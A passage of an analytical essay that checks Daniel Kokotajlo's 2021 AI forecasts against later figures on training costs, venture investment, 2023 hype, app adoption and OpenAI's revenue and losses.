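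Other forecasters did much worse than Kokotajlo, whose forecast was a near miss at $200 million, even though he was writing a year before some of them. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2025 was about $35 million. GPT-4 had already passed that on every measure when OpenAI released it, and Ultra cost more than five times the forecast at cloud prices. Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025.

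### Costs since 2023

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. If costs grew at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Meyer that costs were roughly tripling each year, which would bring the figure to about $2.6 billion by the same date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected even faster growth. In August 2023 he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025.

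Such projections have become harder to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training time, parameter count or amount of data for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without the training time and the number of chips, outsiders cannot calculate chip-hours directly and have to work from estimates of total computation.

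Company accounts provide limited evidence about the cost of a single training run. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which draws on audited financial documents, puts the company's research and development spending at $7.8 billion in 2024. That total covers salaries, experiments and every model in development, so it shows how much OpenAI could afford but not what it spent on any one run. It also rules out a $10 billion run at OpenAI that year.

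We can roughly estimate the cost of later runs by scaling up GPT-4's cost in line with computation, then adjusting for cheaper hardware at the rate Cottier and colleagues used. By this method, Grok-3, which used 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP, had an amortized cost of about $400 million, or $750 million at cloud prices. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 would cost about $550 million amortized, or $1.1 billion at cloud prices. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and the largest runs of 2026 have probably used more than 10²⁷ FLOP. A billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 looks about right, while Amodei's timetable was too fast. If the Grok-3 estimate is roughly correct, even the amortized cost of a run had reached "hundreds of millions" by early 2025, about two years later than Kokotajlo forecast.

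## Did hype and investment surge, and did revenue repay the training costs?

Kokotajlo expected investors to fund many new AI companies, and customers' payments to cover a model's training cost within about a year. Both happened in 2023. But total investment in AI fell that year, and OpenAI, which earned far more from its models than other AI startups did, almost certainly spent more than it took in.

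### Investment

The 2023 entry mentions "tons of VC money flowing into new startups". VC is venture capital, which specialised funds invest in young companies in return for part ownership. Kokotajlo gave no amount, so whether the forecast was right depends on which investments one counts and which year one uses for comparison.

Investment in AI fell in 2023 by the broadest measures. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts private investment in AI companies at $113.0 billion in 2022 and $104.3 billion in 2023. Total corporate investment, which also includes mergers, minority stakes and share offerings, fell from $253.3 billion to $201 billion. But mergers and acquisitions account for three quarters of that fall, and they have little to do with whether a new startup could raise money.

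Private AI investment also held up better than venture funding overall. Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding, found that total venture funding fell by 38% in 2023, while funding for AI startups rose by 9% to almost $50 billion. That is about half of Stanford HAI's figure for private AI investment, so the two clearly define AI differently.

The boom was in generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code. Funding for it grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2024 AI Index Report*, which implies a little over $3 billion for 2022. The growth rates in the 2025 edition imply about $4 billion for 2022 and $28.6 billion for 2023, a sevenfold rise.

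| Category | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture funding of all kinds (Crunchbase) | $462 billion | $285 billion | −38% |
| Total corporate AI investment (2026 AI Index) | $253.3 billion | $201 billion | −21% |
| Private AI investment (2026 AI Index) | $113.0 billion | $104.3 billion | −8% |
| Private AI investment, United States only (2024 AI Index) | $55 billion (implied) | $67.2 billion | +22% |
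| Newly funded AI companies (2024 AI Index) | 1,289 (implied) | 1,812 | +41% |
| Private investment in generative AI (2024 AI Index) | $3.2 billion (implied) | $25.2 billion | Almost eightfold |

The last two rows are closest to what Kokotajlo described, since he was writing about new startups that build on large models, and he was right about those. Private AI investment as a whole reached $145.4 billion in 2021, the boom year in which he wrote the scenario. That was about twice the 2020 figure, and investment in 2023 was 28% lower than in 2021. If "tons" means more than in 2021, the claim was wrong for AI as a whole.

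Much of the money for the leading developers came from outside venture capital. Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, which brought its total to about $13 billion. It was aiming for a $92 billion return on its early investment, according to planning documents from early 2023 that came out in court (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026). A few months after the January agreement, six venture firms together invested $300 million at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022 developing ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023).

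Other developers also relied on large technology companies for money. Anthropic raised $450 million in May, mostly from financial investors, but Amazon then promised it up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion. Inflection AI, which was building a personal assistant called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. The startups used some of this money to rent computing from Microsoft, Google and Amazon or to buy Nvidia's chips, so it went back to the investors.

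Investment totals also leave out what established companies spent from their own budgets. In the financial year covering most of 2023, Nvidia's data-centre sales were about $47.5 billion, nearly twice all private investment in generative AI in 2023. Private AI investment more than tripled from 2023 to 2025, reaching $344.7 billion, according to Stanford HAI. About half of the 2025 total went to generative AI.

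### Hype

Kokotajlo predicted that the hype in 2023 would be "insane", and few people who followed the news that year would disagree. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, two months after its release, and in November Altman announced that it had 100 million weekly users. Stanford HAI counted 394 Fortune 500 earnings calls that mentioned AI in 2023, up from 266 the year before, and generative AI was the most common theme.

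He also predicted that everyone would be talking about the models' common sense, while "bitter thinkpieces" argued that they had none. In March 2023, a prominent example of each view appeared within two weeks of each other.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), an enthusiastic paper from Microsoft, described experiments with an early version of GPT-4. It concluded that the model could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's. In one test of common sense, the researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square, to spread the laptop's weight evenly, and putting the bottle and the nail on top. The older ChatGPT model gave a much less sensible answer.

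The researchers admitted that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal. They tested a version that outsiders could not use, so nobody could repeat the experiments exactly, and their employer was OpenAI's largest investor. OpenAI's own results were easier to compare. GPT-4 scored 95.3%, about as well as people do, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

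The linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, had taken the opposite view in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), an essay in the New York Times. They argued that a system that predicts that a dropped apple will fall does not understand why it falls, and that understanding requires explanations of what could and could not happen. The essay is bitter, and ends by saying of such systems that "we can only laugh or cry at their popularity".

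High test scores do not answer this argument, because Chomsky and his co-authors were asking about explanation rather than correct predictions. But they also suggested that such a program might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone. Readers who tried the sentence found that ChatGPT could explain it correctly.

Kokotajlo predicted only that the dispute would take place, and it did, on the question he named. This prediction was not very risky, because critics were already disputing GPT-3's common sense in 2020 and the scenario mostly extended that argument to a larger audience. He was also right that people would expect AI assistants soon. In November 2023 Bill Gates wrote that within five years people would tell their devices in everyday language what they wanted done.

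### Did the new apps work?

In the scenario, most of the new apps of 2023 "don't actually work yet", but enough do to encourage the developers of the rest. No survey tested the apps one by one, so the best evidence is whether people kept using them.

People who used generative AI apps mostly did not use them often. In September 2023 the venture firm Sequoia reported that the median generative AI app was opened on a given day by 14% of its monthly users, compared with 60% to 65% for the best consumer apps. Sequoia had invested in OpenAI and had reason to be optimistic about these products, which makes its figure more credible. But a low share does not prove that an app fails at its task, since people may need a good translation or a logo only occasionally.

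Auto-GPT is a clearer example of an app that did not work. Released in March 2023, it repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to plan and carry out a task on its own, much like the assistants in the scenario. It fascinated programmers, but it often repeated the same steps or lost track of its goal. Many other developers built on LangChain, a library for linking prompts together that dates from October 2022. Kokotajlo had written that the first "prompt programming libraries" would start to develop in 2022.

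GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked well enough for people to pay for it. Microsoft reported more than a million paying users in October 2023. Inflection did worse despite having much more money. Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff less than nine months after the startup raised $1.3 billion.

McKinsey's annual business survey also fits Kokotajlo's description. According to the survey, which Stanford HAI cites, the share of organisations using any AI rose only from 50% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, despite the hype, then jumped to 78% in 2024. Kokotajlo had predicted that some of the apps that didn't work in 2023 would start to work in 2024. The survey measures use rather than quality, but if he was right, one would expect widespread adoption a year after the hype.

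### The estimate behind the revenue forecast

In the fifth footnote of *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo based his revenue forecast on an estimate that GPT-3 was earning $120 million a year, about 20 times its training cost.

OpenAI's revenue from all its products in 2022 was just $28 million, according to *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023). The company was growing, so it presumably earned less in 2021, and the footnote's estimate of GPT-3's revenue was therefore at least four times too high.

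It is easy to arrive at such a number from public information. OpenAI announced in March 2021 that GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, or about 6 billion tokens. The list price of the largest version was 6 cents per thousand tokens, and

6 billion ÷ 1,000 × $0.06 × 365 ≈ $130 million a year.

But this calculation assumes that every customer paid full price for the most expensive version. OpenAI also sold smaller versions for much less and gave new users free credit. Kokotajlo's estimate may or may not have come from a calculation like this one, but an outsider could easily get the revenue wrong this way.

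The error did not undermine his conclusion. GPT-3 cost about $6 million to train by the footnote's own ratio, so even revenue of $28 million a year would repay that in under three months. But the error meant that Kokotajlo was predicting much faster growth than he realised. To repay a $200 million training run in a year, a company already earning $120 million would have to grow by two thirds, while OpenAI had to grow sevenfold from its 2022 revenue.

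### Revenue against one training run

OpenAI grew even faster than that. Its monthly revenue was about $17 million near the start of 2023, judging by the growth rate in Ma's *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (2024). Taylor reported that it was around $80 million by August. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gives annualized revenue of $2 billion for 2023 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026).

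Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $2 billion is what OpenAI would have earned in a year at its December rate. It earned much less during 2023, roughly $700 million to $850 million if revenue grew steadily between the reported figures. That is still about four times the $200 million estimate for the year that The Decoder had cited.

How quickly OpenAI's revenue repaid the cost of training GPT-4 depends on which cost figure one uses and whether one first subtracts the expense of running the models. Epoch AI (2025) estimated that the revenue grew at an annual rate of 13.8-fold between March and December 2023. If growth was steady, one can estimate the payback time by adding up revenue from GPT-4's release on 14 March until it reaches a given cost.

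The earliest usable figures for the cost of serving users are from 2024. TechSpot puts OpenAI's cost of revenue that year at $2.65 billion, against revenue of about $3.7 billion. That left about 28% of revenue for everything else. The last column below assumes the same margin in 2023.

| Cost to be repaid | Amount | Months, counting all revenue | Months, after the cost of serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
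| GPT-4's final run, amortized | $40 million | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4's final run, cloud price | $78 million | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4's whole development, amortized, with staff | $140–190 million | 4–5 | 8–10 |
| The least that "hundreds of millions" can mean | $200 million | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-4's cluster, bought outright | $800 million | 10 | 18 |

Only the cost of buying the whole cluster takes much more than a year to recoup. These figures credit GPT-4 with all of OpenAI's revenue, although many business customers were paying for the cheaper GPT-3.5. If GPT-4 brought in half of that revenue, OpenAI would need about nine months to recoup the cost of the final training run at cloud prices, after subtracting the cost of serving users, and about thirteen months for a $200 million run. Both fit Kokotajlo's forecast because he wrote "within a year or so".

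The 2025 LessWrong evaluator ranked this among the scenario's most impressive predictions, and comparing revenue with the cost of a single training run supports that ranking. Collier based her similar verdict on the $2 billion of annualized revenue, but the lower total for the year is enough to support it. The evidence is mostly about one company, though. Anthropic's annualized revenue was only about $100 million at the end of 2023, and Google had barely begun to sell access to Gemini.

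### Revenue against all of OpenAI's costs

OpenAI's total revenue fell far short of its costs. In 2022 it covered around 5% of them, and the company lost about $540 million, twice as much as the year before. Its computing bill and its profit or loss for 2023 are less well documented, but later figures allow a rough estimate of the computing bill.

Friar reports that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws, was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024. Stanford HAI puts OpenAI's computing spending at $5.8 billion in 2024. At the same cost per gigawatt, the 2023 bill would be about $1.9 billion. If spending instead grew at a steady rate from $416 million in 2022, a figure that includes data, to $5.8 billion in 2024, the 2023 bill would be about $1.6 billion. Either estimate could be well off, but both are about twice OpenAI's likely revenue for the year, and neither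 includes salaries. The company therefore probably lost more in 2023 than in 2022.

Microsoft covered the gap. In return, Taylor reported, it was entitled to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment. Without such an investor, OpenAI could not have repaid the cost of GPT-4 while training a much larger successor.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic explained in 2025 how a developer can lose money even if each of its models, counted as a separate business, is profitable. In his example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. But in 2024 it also spends $1 billion on the next model, so its accounts show a large loss.

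Amodei's argument is sound as accounting, but it leaves out why developers keep training new models. A company that stopped would save the $1 billion but soon lose its customers to a rival with a better model, so part of the cost of each new model goes toward keeping existing revenue. The argument also holds only while each model earns more than it cost, and developers must commit to the next model before they know whether that model will.

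OpenAI's losses have grown since, with an operating loss of $8.78 billion in 2024 and $20.92 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the company's total spending for 2025, so revenue covered about 38% of costs, up from about 30% the year before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). It had spent about $30 million on computing in 2017.
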